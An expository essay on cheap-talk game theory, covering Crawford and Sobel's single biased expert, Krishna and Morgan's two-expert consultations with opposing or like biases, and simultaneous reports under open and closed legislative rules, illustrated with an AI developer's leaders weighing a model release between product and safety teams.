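# Consulting experts with opposing biases before a decision

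## Why an interested expert holds back information

Decision makers often know less about the matter than their advisers, who often have a stake in the decision. Chief executives listen to investment bankers who earn fees on mergers, and political leaders listen to generals whose careers depend on what is decided. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, used cases like these to ask how a leader should put together a "cabinet" of advisers, and in particular whether she gains by consulting two with opposing biases. Their work belongs to a branch of game theory that studies how much information one person passes to another when they disagree about how to use it.

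The same problem comes up at companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. Before a new model goes out, the company's leaders must decide whether to release it to nobody, some vetted customers, every subscriber, or the whole public. The leaders have not studied the model closely, but the product and safety teams have. The product team wants a wider release than the leaders would choose if they knew what the team knows, and the safety team wants a narrower one. Whether the leaders should listen to both teams depends on how much they would miss by listening to only one, so the theory starts with a single adviser.

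The *decision-maker* is the person or body that chooses the action but lacks the information, here the company's leadership. An *expert* is an informed adviser who cares about the decision. The technical literature calls the expert the sender and the decision-maker the receiver. The *state*, written θ, is the fact that determines which action is best for the decision-maker. In the release example, actions lie on a scale from 0, where the model stays in house, to 1, where anybody can use it, and θ is the point the leaders would pick if they knew everything. An expert's *bias*, written b, is the gap between the action the expert wants and the action the decision-maker would want if she knew the state. A product team with a bias of 0.1 wants 0.5 when 0.4 is right, and 0.8 when 0.7 is right. Two experts have *opposing biases* when one wants a higher action than the decision-maker would and the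 other wants a lower one, and *like biases* when both want a higher action or both want a lower one.

The team and the leaders both want a wider release when the model is safer, and they disagree only about how wide. Without some common ground like this, talk would be useless, because in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, no message helps the listener.

*Cheap talk* means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that nobody can check and that bind nobody. This is a strict assumption for a company with test logs and staff who will remember next year who said what, and much of the later theory relaxes it. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The decision-maker's beliefs must also match what the expert actually does. For example, if he says "wide" exactly when θ is above one half,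 she concludes from hearing "wide" that θ is above one half.

### Why she cannot simply take his word

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the basic model. The expert learns the state θ and sends a message to the decision-maker, who then picks an action y. She knows his bias b but not the state, and she cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding. Most applications use the *uniform-quadratic case*, in which every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely and each person's loss is the squared distance between y and their ideal action. The decision-maker loses (y − θ)² and the expert loses (y − θ − b)². Her best action is always the average of the states she still considers possible, so she picks 1/2 if she learns nothing.

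Suppose the leaders believe whatever the product team reports, and the right release is 0.4. If the team honestly reports 0.4, it gets 0.4, but it wants 0.5 and can get that by reporting 0.5. So *full revelation*, an equilibrium in which the decision-maker always learns the exact state, cannot exist here, because the expert would always do better by reporting θ + b. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the professor gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and says that the conflict is very serious, without mentioning his own preference. A product team would presumably say that the risks look mild.

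The leaders can't correct for the bias even if they know it. If they subtract 0.1 from every report, the team adds 0.2. If they subtract 0.2, it adds 0.3, and so on until the team's reports reach the top of the scale.

The argument assumes the expert can tell small lies, and it weakens when he can't. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example with four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, the expert has a reason to lie in state 0, because the truth leaves him 3/16 short of what he wants, while claiming 1/4 puts him only 1/16 over. But with a bias below 1/8, the smallest available lie overshoots his ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so he tells the truth. A mildly biased team could therefore be entirely honest with its leaders if there were only a few situations to tell apart. As the states get closer together, smaller lies become possible and this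 exception disappears.

### What gets through instead

An expert can credibly say "low" or "high" even when he cannot credibly give a number. Suppose he says "low" when the state θ is below some break point t and "high" when it is above. The decision-maker picks the midpoint of the lower interval, t/2, when she hears "low", and the midpoint of the upper interval, (1 + t)/2, when she hears "high". The expert will follow this rule only if he is indifferent between the two messages when the state is t. If he preferred "high" there, he would also prefer it just below t, and would say "high" when the rule calls for "low".

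At state t his ideal action is t + b. Squared losses are symmetric, so indifference means that t + b lies halfway between the two actions:

t + b = ½ [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

If b = 1/12, the break is at 1/3, and the decision-maker picks 1/6 after "low" and 2/3 after "high". At the break, the expert wants 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, which is 1/4 away from both 1/6 and 2/3.

The expert reports honestly because the split is lopsided. "High" covers such a wide range that reporting it raises the action sharply, and an expert with a modest bias does not want that when the state is low. For example, a product team that privately thinks 0.25 is right would like 0.33. Saying "high" would get it 0.67, so it says "low" and accepts 0.17.

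The same reasoning covers any number of intervals. At each break point the expert must be indifferent between the action just below and the action just above, and in the uniform-quadratic case this makes every interval longer than the one before it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length d, the lengths are d, d + 4b, d + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1. Hence

d = 1/N − 2(N − 1)b.

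The first interval must have positive length, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. At b = 1/12, an equilibrium can have at most two intervals, because with three the expression is 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/12 = 1 and the first interval would have zero length.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, with one expert and one round of talk, no code can convey more than intervals do, because every equilibrium is in effect a report of which interval the state lies in. To see why, take any two actions that the expert can bring about, and find the state at which he is indifferent between them. He chooses the lower action in lower states and the higher action in higher states. The decision-maker averages over the states behind each message, so she never sets the lower action above that state or the higher action below it. The expert's ideal action at that state is b above it and,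 because he is indifferent, halfway between the two actions. The actions must therefore be at least 2b apart, and only a limited number of actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that equilibria with these intervals exist, so the theorem stands.) The result requires that the expert's choice of message have no direct effect on his payoff. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, shows that even small penalties for departing from a private reference point, such as an internal score, can bring communication close to full revelation.

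### The price of one biased adviser

Within an interval of length L the decision-maker picks the midpoint, and her average squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval adds L³/12 to her expected loss. Summing over N intervals that grow by 4b gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss she bears because the bias makes the intervals unequal. With b = 1/12 and N = 2, the sum is 1/48 + 1/144 = 1/36, or about 0.028. With no advice she loses 1/12, about 0.083, so a moderately biased expert removes two thirds of the loss.

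| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Break points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 1/12 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.028 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

For biases up to 1/4, the loss stays close to b/3 and never exceeds it. An expert who always wants more is most precise about low states, where his report goes against his interest, and vaguest about high ones. If the product team's bias is 1/40, the leaders can distinguish a model that should reach almost nobody from one that should reach a fifth of the scale, but they get the same report for every model from 0.6 upward.

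A lone expert conveys nothing once his bias b reaches 1/4, where the break point 1/2 − 2b falls to zero. The literature calls an expert an *extremist* if he prefers the furthest action on his side to the right action in every state, and a *moderate* otherwise. In the uniform-quadratic case, an extremist has a bias of 1/2 or more. Moderates with biases from 1/4 up to 1/2 are therefore useless when consulted alone, but Krishna and Morgan found that some of them become useful when consulted alongside an expert biased the other way.

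The expert gains nothing by holding back information. The decision-maker's action is right on average whatever he does, so he cannot shift it upward over the long run. His expected loss is hers plus b². At b = 1/12, his loss is about 0.035, but it would be 0.007 if he could commit to telling the truth. He would willingly make that commitment before learning the state, but would want to break it once he knew the state.

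### Several equilibria, and which one to compare

The analysis above assumes that the expert and the decision-maker settle on the most detailed set of intervals available, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require this. There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them. If the leaders ignore the product team, the team has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if its words carry no information, the leaders are right to ignore them. There are also equilibria with every number of intervals between one, which is babbling, and the maximum. With b = 1/40, there is one equilibrium each with one, two, three and four intervals, and the decision-maker's expected losses are about 0.083, 0.021, 0.011 and 0.008, respectively.

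Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, separate this kind of multiplicity from two harmless kinds. One is that any word can stand for any interval, just as a white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. The other concerns *off-path beliefs*, meaning what the decision-maker concludes from messages that should never occur in equilibrium. With a single expert these hardly matter, because she can treat a strange message as if it were one of the usual ones, and then he gains nothing by sending it. (With two experts who may contradict each other they matter a great deal.)

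Analysts customarily compare the most informative equilibria, usually because both sides prefer them. In the uniform-quadratic case, each additional interval lowers the expected losses of both the expert and the decision maker, so they would agree on the finest equilibrium partition if they could discuss beforehand how to communicate. Their shared preference does not by itself show that they will reach that equilibrium.

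*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) offers a firmer one. An equilibrium fails its test if an expert in the lowest state would gain if he could prove that the state was the lowest. It seems natural that he could be believed, since a product team that says "do not release this at all" is hardly saying so out of self-interest. Under babbling with b = 1/12, the expert in state 0 wants a decision of 1/12 and gets 1/2, so he would much rather prove the state and get 0. In the two-interval equilibrium he gets 1/6, which is as far from 1/12 as 0 is, so he has no reason to prove it. Under a standard condition that the uniform-quadratic case meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) reaches a similar answer by adding a small penalty for some lies. Babbling then survives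 only where no informative equilibrium was possible without the penalty.

Gordon and colleagues reach the same result another way. They assume that the expert and the decision-maker share an ordering of messages, so that a stronger phrase never leads to a lower action. They then repeatedly eliminate strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Only the most informative outcome is left, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move also reach it. In that outcome, an expert with an upward bias uses only the strongest phrases in the vocabulary, but his exaggeration doesn't mislead the decision-maker, who knows how to interpret it.

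All these arguments assume that words have some shared meaning or that people are at least a little honest, which pure cheap talk models leave out. That seems a fair assumption about colleagues in one company. But a leadership that has stopped listening to one of its teams is also in equilibrium, and the theory does little to explain how it would start listening again.

A lone expert can also do better than the most informative equilibrium if the conversation isn't limited to one clear message. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that a small chance of garbling the message improves the outcome for almost every bias. It uses an older example in which a player sends a carrier pigeon in only one of two states, and the bird gets lost half the time. If the pigeon arrives, the listener knows the state. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so she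 learns less from its absence, and the sender becomes willing to use a pigeon where he would not have sent a reliable message. Several rounds of conversation can have a similar effect. In comparisons where a second expert appears to beat a single one, the single expert usually speaks only once and the decision-maker hears him perfectly. A better-designed conversation with him alone might have provided part of the advantage.

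## Two experts who speak in turn

Krishna and Morgan added a second expert to the single-expert model. Both experts know the state exactly, and everyone knows both experts' biases. One expert speaks in public, the other hears him and then speaks, and the decision-maker chooses an action. Each expert speaks once, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

Both experts know the same thing, so if the first were honest, the decision maker would not need the second. Any gain from consulting both has to come from the effect each expert has on what the other is willing to say. This makes the model narrow, since people usually seek a second opinion because two advisers know more than one. But it isolates the value of a conflict between advisers.

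If neither expert knew about the other, the decision maker would always gain a little by comparing their reports. Suppose their biases are 1/40 and 1/9, both upward. Her expected loss would be 0.0083 if she consulted only the less biased expert, and 0.0081 if she overlaid his intervals with the other expert's. But experts who know about each other report differently, and this small gain disappears.

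The model uses a stricter notion of equilibrium than before, called *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It requires everyone's reply to be in their own interest after every message, including messages that no one sends in equilibrium. So the second expert cannot deter the first by threatening a reply that he would not want to give once the first had spoken.

### Why the full truth does not come out

Suppose both experts want a higher action than the decision-maker does, and she always adopts the lower of their two reports. The first expert may still exaggerate, because he expects the second to repeat his figure. For example, let the state be 0.4 and the biases 1/40 and 1/9, so that the first expert wants 0.425 and the second wants 0.511. If the first reports 0.425, the second would rather repeat it than report 0.4, because 0.425 is closer to what he wants. If the second instead told the truth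 whatever he heard, the first would gain nothing by exaggerating, because she would ignore his higher figure.

When the experts have opposing biases, the obstacle to full disclosure lies at the end of the scale. Suppose one expert, the booster, wants an action 1/12 above the state, and the other, the sceptic, wants one 1/12 below it. The sceptic speaks first. Suppose also that the decision maker learns the truth in every state. In state 0.96, the sceptic would like to pretend that the state is 0.95. To deter him, the booster needs a reply that raises the action to at least 0.96. But the booster could give the same reply in state 0.95, after the sceptic has reported honestly, and he would do so because he wants an action above 1 in that state. The decision maker would then not choose 0.95 in state 0.95, which contradicts the assumption that she always learns the truth.

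This argument works only near the top of the scale. In the middle, a reply can raise the action so far that even the booster would not want it after an honest report. The best equilibrium with opposing experts depends on such replies.

### Two experts who lean the same way

In the earlier example, the two experts have upward biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The less biased expert alone can divide the scale at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The more biased expert alone can divide it only once, at 5/18, which leaves the decision maker with a loss of 0.033. If she listens to both, the best equilibrium in which both sets of messages matter has breaks at 1/72, 23/180 and 41/120, or about 0.014, 0.128 and 0.342. Her loss is then 0.0247, about three times her loss with the less biased expert alone.

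At a break between two actions, the less biased expert must not prefer the higher one. If he did, the more biased expert would prefer it too. In a state just below the break, whoever spoke first would then send the message meant for states above it, and the other would agree. In the uniform-quadratic case, each interval must therefore be longer than the one before it by at least four times the smaller bias. With the less biased expert alone, the difference is exactly that amount, so adding a second expert biased in the same direction can make the intervals more unequal but not less.

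In the example, the intervals have lengths of about 0.014, 0.114, 0.214 and 0.658. The first two increases are 0.1, which is four times 1/40. The last is 0.444, which is four times 1/9, because the keener expert separates the top two intervals. This moves his break and the others down the scale, leaving nearly two thirds of it in the top interval.

The second expert restrains the first in some of these equilibria. Krishna and Morgan give another equilibrium for the same biases, with breaks at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. Just above the lowest break, the milder expert would prefer the lowest action to the one he is supposed to recommend. He doesn't ask for it because the keener expert would object and get the decision maker to choose a much higher one. But this threat only stops the milder expert from understating, which is hardly the problem when both experts want a higher action than she does.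 It allows the lowest break to be lower than he would put it himself, which makes it less useful to her. Her loss in this equilibrium is 0.0250.

Adding a second expert who is biased in the same direction as the first, but more strongly, never helps the decision maker, however close the two biases are. Krishna and Morgan compare this result to Gresham's law, the old claim that bad money drives good money out of circulation. The decision maker need not be worse off, since she can ignore the more biased expert and return to an expected loss of 0.0083. All three would agree to that beforehand, even the more biased expert, because his expected loss rises and falls with hers.

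The proof covers equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower action, but others exist. With biases of 11/160 and 3/20 and the milder expert speaking first, there is an equilibrium in which the action rises from 0.1475 to 0.19, falls back to 0.1475 for states between 0.28 and 0.34, and then jumps to 0.67. In that middle range, all three people would prefer 0.19. The milder expert can't bring this about, because if he suggested it, the keener one would hold out for 0.67. The decision maker's loss is 0.027, compared with 0.022 if she consults the milder expert alone. In the uniform-quadratic case, no such equilibrium exists when the keener expert speaks first.

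### Two experts who lean opposite ways

The booster has a bias of plus 1/12 and the sceptic has a bias of minus 1/12. Consulting either one alone leaves her with a loss of 0.028. A simple way to use both is to ask each about the part of the scale where the truth goes against his interest. The booster says whether the state is below 2/9, and the sceptic says whether it is above 7/9. She chooses 1/9 if the booster says "low", 8/9 if the sceptic says "high", and 1/2 if neither does.

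At 2/9, the booster wants 2/9 + 1/12 = 11/36, which is halfway between 1/9 and 1/2, so he is willing to put his break there. The sceptic is in the mirror-image position at 7/9. The three intervals have lengths 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, and her loss falls to 0.016. If the experts contradicted each other, with the booster saying "low" and the sceptic "high", she could choose 1/2, and then neither could gain by causing a contradiction. The arrangement works whichever expert speaks first.

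This is much better than consulting one expert, and it doesn't require anyone to be clever. But each expert still gives separate evidence about his own end of the scale. She can learn far more if one of them checks the other.

### The self-serving test

The sceptic speaks first and names a figure, m₁. The booster then agrees or proposes a correction, m₂. The decision-maker supposes that the sceptic told the truth and works out whether the booster would then gain from his correction. If so, the correction is *self-serving*, and she ignores it and follows the sceptic. Otherwise, she adopts it.

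Suppose the sceptic's figure, m₁, is the true state. The booster wants m₁ + b, and with squared losses he prefers every action strictly between m₁ and m₁ + 2b to m₁. An upward correction therefore passes the test only if it raises the sceptic's figure by at least 2b, which is 1/6 when b = 1/12.

Let the state be 0.5. If the sceptic honestly says 0.5, the booster would like 0.583, but she ignores any correction between 0.5 and 0.667. He could ask for 0.667 and get it, but that is as far above what he wants as 0.5 is below it. So he has nothing to gain, and he agrees. The sceptic wants 0.417, and he can try other figures:

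| Sceptic's report | Booster's reply | Action | Distance from what the sceptic wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | corrects to 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 0.45 | corrects to 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | agrees | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 0.55 | agrees | 0.550 | 0.133 |

The sceptic wants a low action, and he does best by reporting the truth. If he understates his figure even slightly, the booster will want to make a correction large enough to pass the test, and the action will then be at least b above the truth. If he overstates it, he raises the action himself.

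The decision maker can believe a large correction because the booster would have had no reason to make it after an honest first report. But she can't learn anything from a small one, because a booster always wants a bit more.

Krishna and Morgan's 1999 draft uses a slightly simpler rule, under which the decision-maker ignores everything the booster says except a large upward correction. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, states the full test, which also counts a downward correction from the booster. The two versions lead to the same result here because the sceptic has no wish to overstate.

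The decision-maker is not bound to this rule. She follows it because of what she would believe if the experts contradicted each other. These beliefs are off-path, since the experts never contradict each other in this equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan suggest thinking of her as choosing a language. She decides what each pair of messages will mean, and the experts' behaviour must then be consistent with that meaning. The booster is useful because he could object to the sceptic's figure, even though an outsider watching the meetings would see him endorse it every time and might think he added nothing.

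### Where the truth stops

When the sceptic's figure, m₁, exceeds 1 − 2b, the booster's correction would have to be above 1 to pass the test. The decision maker would never choose an action above 1, whatever she believed about the state, so the booster cannot credibly object and the sceptic can shade his report freely.

In these states the sceptic simply says that the state is near the top, and she picks 1 − b, the midpoint of the stretch from 1 − 2b to 1. Below 1 − 2b she learns the exact state. Krishna and Morgan call this a *semi-revealing* equilibrium. By the same formula as for a lone expert's intervals, her expected loss is

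(2b)³/12.

With b = 1/12 this is 1/2592, or about 0.0004. The booster alone would leave her with a loss of 0.028, about seventy times as much. The end of the scale causes all the remaining loss. As Miura explains, if the state had no upper or lower limit, the same test would reveal it fully.

The formula includes the booster's bias but not the sceptic's, because the sceptic only has to dislike overshooting, and one who wants far less dislikes it at least as much as one who wants slightly less. Krishna and Morgan's draft gives the size of his bias no role, which is a slight overstatement. If his bias is less than half the booster's, then in state 1 he would rather have 1 than 1 − b, and he can get it by deliberately understating and letting the booster correct him. The decision-maker can prevent this by letting him divide the top stretch into intervals of his own, as a lone expert would, which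 also reduces her loss a little further.

A lone booster's highest break always lies below 1 − 2b. Therefore, if the booster is not an extremist, the decision maker learns more in the semi-revealing equilibrium, including everything he would have told her if he were the only expert.

| Bias of the booster, who speaks last | States she learns exactly | Loss with him alone | Loss when a sceptic speaks first (at most) |
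|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | below 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.00001 |
| 1/12 | below 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
| 1/5 | below 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.005 |
| 1/4 | below 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 | below 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 1/2 or more | none | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A booster with a bias of 1/3 is useless to the decision maker on his own. If a sceptic speaks before him, she does slightly better than she would with a lone expert who has a quarter of the booster's bias.

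### Extremists, and who should have the last word

The expert who speaks last does the checking, so the one with the smaller bias should go last. If their biases are equal in size, the order changes only which part of the scale the last speaker is vague about. With biases of 1/12, a booster who speaks last is vague about the top sixth, so a developer's leaders don't know how widely to release a very safe model. A sceptic who speaks last is vague about the bottom sixth, so they don't know whether to release a dangerous model at all.

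The order matters much more when one expert is an extremist. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the sceptic has a bias of 1/2, which makes him an extremist, and the booster has a bias of 1/3. The decision maker learns nothing if the booster speaks first, but she learns every state below 1/3 exactly if the sceptic does. All three people prefer this second outcome to her consulting either expert alone.

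An extremist's correction would have to move the action by 2b to pass the test. For him, 2b is at least the length of the whole scale, so no correction the decision maker could adopt is large enough. The first expert knows this and can slant his report without worrying that the extremist will correct it.

Even a mild expert loses his usefulness as a partner if an extremist speaks after him. When a decision maker consults a booster whose bias is 1/12 and then an extreme sceptic, she learns no more than the booster would have told her alone, and her loss is 0.028. If the sceptic speaks first, the decision maker's loss is at most 0.0004, even though neither expert's views have changed.

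When both experts are extremists, changing the order in which they speak doesn't help. Neither can make a credible correction, so neither fears being corrected, and the decision-maker does no better than if she had asked nobody. Krishna and Morgan call this the *crossfire effect*, after *Crossfire*, an American television programme that they found singularly uninformative, in which a committed partisan of the right faced one of the left. The result counts against picking the fiercest advocate on each side and judging between them, at least when each advocate speaks only once. The decision-maker can include one fierce advocate if he speaks first and a moderate expert answers him.

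### Letting the first expert reply

In their article as published in 2001, Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. Near the top of the scale, the booster cannot check the sceptic because there is no room above, but the sceptic can check the booster because there is plenty of room below. With biases of 1/12, a booster with the last word can reveal every state below 5/6, and a sceptic with the last word can reveal every state above 1/6. Together these ranges cover the scale, and three speeches are enough for the decision maker to use both checks.

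One arrangement that does this starts from a dividing line at 1/2:

1. The sceptic either names a figure below 1/2 or says "upper half".
2. If he names a figure, the booster agrees or corrects it upward, and she applies the self-serving test as before. The debate ends there.
3. If he says "upper half", the booster names a figure. If it is above 1/2, the sceptic may correct it downward, and she adopts the correction only if it is at least twice the sceptic's own bias below the booster's figure. If it is 1/2 or less, she adopts it at once.

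Suppose the state is 0.7 and the sceptic has said "upper half". The booster wants 0.783. If the booster says 0.75, the sceptic can get any figure up to 0.583. The sceptic wants 0.617, so he takes 0.583. That is much worse for the booster than 0.7, so the booster tells the truth.

The arrangement fails without the last clause of step 3, which has her adopt a low figure from the booster at once. In state 0.3 the sceptic wants 0.217. Without the clause, he could say "upper half", wait for the booster to name a figure above 1/2, and then correct it down to exactly 0.217. The clause lets the booster respond to "upper half" with 0.383, the figure he wants, which leaves the sceptic worse off than if he had told the truth. When the state is in the upper half, the booster has no reason to name a low figure, because doing so would only lower the action.

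The dividing line need not be 1/2. It must be high enough to leave room for the sceptic's corrections below it and low enough to leave room for the booster's above it. If the sceptic's bias has size a and the booster's has size b, it must lie between 2a and 1 − 2b. Such a line exists whenever

a + b ≤ 1/2.

When the sum is larger, there is a range of states in which the booster prefers 1 to the right action and the sceptic prefers 0 to it. In those states, neither expert can credibly correct the other.

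Two experts with opposing biases of 1/4 only just meet the condition. Either expert would tell the decision maker nothing if she consulted him alone, and if each spoke once, they would leave half the scale unresolved. If a rebuttal is allowed, they can tell her everything. Full disclosure is impossible if either expert is an extremist, because his bias alone reaches the limit.

### What the results depend on

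Krishna and Morgan are open about assuming that both experts see the state perfectly and so have the same information. They made this assumption so that any gain would come from the interaction between the experts, but it leaves out the ordinary benefit of pooling what different people know. The result about like biases is the easiest to misuse. It does not justify ignoring a second adviser on the same side who has seen something the first one missed.

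The self-serving test also depends heavily on perfect information. When reports never differ in equilibrium, the decision maker can treat a difference between them as evidence of a lie. If experts make honest mistakes, their reports will routinely differ. Ambrus and Lu (2013) point out in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* that arrangements that punish experts for mismatched reports fail under even the smallest errors of observation. The kind of error also matters. Miura studied a version of the test for decisions with two aspects and found that it still brings out the truth if the last speaker occasionally sees nothing, but not if both experts see the state with small errors of their own.

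She must also know the biases, because she uses the booster's to decide how large a correction has to be. Mistakes about it do limited harm, provided that both experts know the true figure and what she believes. Suppose she thinks the booster's bias is 1/12 when it is really 1/8, and the true figure is 0.5. If the sceptic reported honestly, the booster would gain by asking for 0.667. The sceptic prevents this by reporting 0.542, just high enough that the booster no longer gains by asking for more, and she ends up 0.042 too high. If she thinks the bias is 1/8 and it is really 1/12, the sceptic can safely lower his report to 0.458. In both cases her error equals her mistake about the bias. Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts* works through an example in which each expert's bias is private. Two experts still do better than one, although she learns more if they report at the same time than if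 they speak in turn.

The model also covers only two experts, who speak in a fixed order, while real advisers interrupt each other and come back to points. Krishna and Morgan expected the semi-revealing equilibrium to hold with more experts as long as the mildest does not speak first, but they left open whether a larger group could do even better.

The most doubtful assumption is probably the choice of equilibrium. All of these comparisons use the most informative equilibrium, or at least a very informative one. With one expert, the decision-maker needs to know little more than how far to discount his words for the most informative equilibrium to hold. With two, she has to hold quite particular beliefs about contradictions she has never seen, and both experts have to know that she holds them. The model doesn't explain how the three would arrive at that understanding. When Minozzi and Woon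 (2019) had laboratory subjects play a game with advisers who spoke in turn, the decision-makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether or not the advisers' biases were opposed.

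## Two experts who report at the same time on a single question

Advisers sometimes report without hearing each other. Two teams may hand in written assessments on the same morning, or the decision-makers may see each team alone. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, thought this was the normal case in politics, because policymakers seldom disclose what their experts have told them. Neither expert can object to the other's lie or go along with it, so much depends on what the decision-maker concludes when the two reports conflict.

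### Two committee members and a legislature

The first model of this kind came from political science. In 1989 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel studied a legislature that doesn't know the state and hears from two committee members who do. One member wants a policy that is b above the right one, and the other wants one that is b below it. Under the *open rule*, the legislature listens to both and can adopt any policy, so their messages are cheap talk. Under the *closed rule*, one member writes a bill, the other comments on it, and the legislature must choose between the bill and a fixed status quo. A developer's leaders work under an open rule if they can choose any release, and under a closed rule if the product team drafts a launch plan and they can only approve it or keep the current arrangement.

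Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) restate the model for the uniform-quadratic case in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*. Under the open rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the legislature learns nothing from conflicting reports, so it picks 1/2, as it would with no reports. The two members are again the booster and the sceptic, with biases of 1/12. If the state is 0.4, the booster wants 0.483. Honest agreement with the sceptic would get him 0.4 and contradiction would get him 0.5, so he prefers to contradict. If the state is 0.3, he wants 0.383, which is closer to 0.3 than to 0.5, so he tells the truth.

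In general, one of the two gains from a contradiction whenever the state is less than 2b from 1/2. The members therefore reveal every state below 1/2 − 2b and every state above 1/2 + 2b, and the legislature picks 1/2 for everything in between. Its expected loss is

(4b)³/12.

With b = 1/12, this loss is about 0.003, a ninth of the loss with a lone expert. But it is eight times the loss when the two experts speak in turn, because the stretch they leave vague is twice as long when they report at the same time. That stretch covers the whole scale once b reaches 1/4. A lone expert also stops being useful at that point, so in this equilibrium a second expert helps only when a lone expert would already be useful.

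Under the closed rule, suppose the booster writes the bill and the status quo is 1/2. In most states the booster proposes his own ideal, θ + b, and the sceptic supports it because the status quo is even further from the sceptic's ideal. In states close to 1/2, the legislature keeps the status quo. In states between 1/2 + b and 1/2 + 3b, the sceptic prefers the status quo to the booster's ideal, so the booster offers a compromise that the sceptic likes exactly as much as the status quo.

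With biases of 0.1, the legislature loses 0.0073 under the closed rule and 0.0053 under the open one. About half of the closed-rule loss comes from the policy's average tilt in the booster's favour, and the rest from unpredictable misses, which are smaller than under the open rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that restrictive rules bring out more information but slant the policy. At biases of 0.2, the added information outweighs the slant, and the legislature loses less than half as much under the closed rule as under the open one.

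### How contradictions can be made unprofitable

Krishna and Morgan challenged this in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001). They found that two opposed experts can reveal everything under the open rule, while the closed rule always wastes some information. Their result differs from Gilligan and Krehbiel's because of the off-path beliefs. Krishna and Morgan let the legislature's response to a contradiction between the experts depend on what each expert said, while in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium the response is always the same.

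The idea is easiest to see when both experts are biased in the same direction. Suppose both want a higher action than the decision-maker does, and she believes whichever report is lower. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because she ignores the higher report. He loses by understating. So both tell the truth, however large their biases. This rule fails when the experts speak in turn, because the second can repeat the first one's exaggeration. When they report at the same time, neither knows whether the other has exaggerated.

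With opposing biases, she needs a more elaborate rule. Let the booster have a bias of b and report r, and let the sceptic have a bias of size a and report s. When r and s differ, she can't tell who lied, so her action has to be unattractive to both possible liars:

- If the sceptic's figure is true, the booster lied, and he gains from any action between s and s + 2b.
- If the booster's figure is true, the sceptic lied, and he gains from any action between r − 2a and r.

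The decision maker needs an action outside both ranges. If the booster has named the lower figure, the midpoint between the reports works because whoever lied did so against his own interest. If the booster has named the higher figure, as one would expect, she can choose an end of the scale. Battaglini gives a rule of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, she concludes that the state is 0 if r is at least 2a, and that it is 1 otherwise.

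With biases of 1/12 and a true state of 0.5, the rule has these results:

| Booster's report | Sceptic's report | Action | Liar's distance from what he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | nobody lied; each is 0.083 away |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.583 (booster) |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.417 (sceptic) |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.108 (booster) |

The rule works as long as a + b ≤ 1/2, and Battaglini proved that no rule works when a + b is larger. Suppose both biases are 0.3, the booster reports 0.55 and the sceptic reports 0.45. If the state is 0.45, the booster gains from any action above 0.45. If the state is 0.55, the sceptic gains from any action below 0.55. Any action taken after these reports would therefore reward one of them for lying in at least one of the two states.

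This is the condition under which a debate with a rebuttal reveals everything. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that whether a fully revealing equilibrium exists depends only on the biases and the set of possible states, not on how likely each state is. If the scale has no ends, one always exists. When none exists, there are two ranges of states such that, in any equilibrium, the decision-maker misses by at least some fixed amount throughout at least one of them.

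Under the closed rule she doesn't have this freedom. Suppose the status quo is 1/2, the state is 0.55 and the booster honestly proposes 0.55. The sceptic prefers 1/2, so he will object if that could defeat the bill. To get 0.55, she must therefore adopt the bill whatever he says. But then the booster could also propose 0.55 when the state is 0.52 and be sure of getting it, so she can't learn the truth in both states. The best equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan found under the closed rule has a loss of 4b³/3, a quarter of the loss in Gilligan and Krehbiel's open-rule equilibrium, and it doesn't favour the booster.

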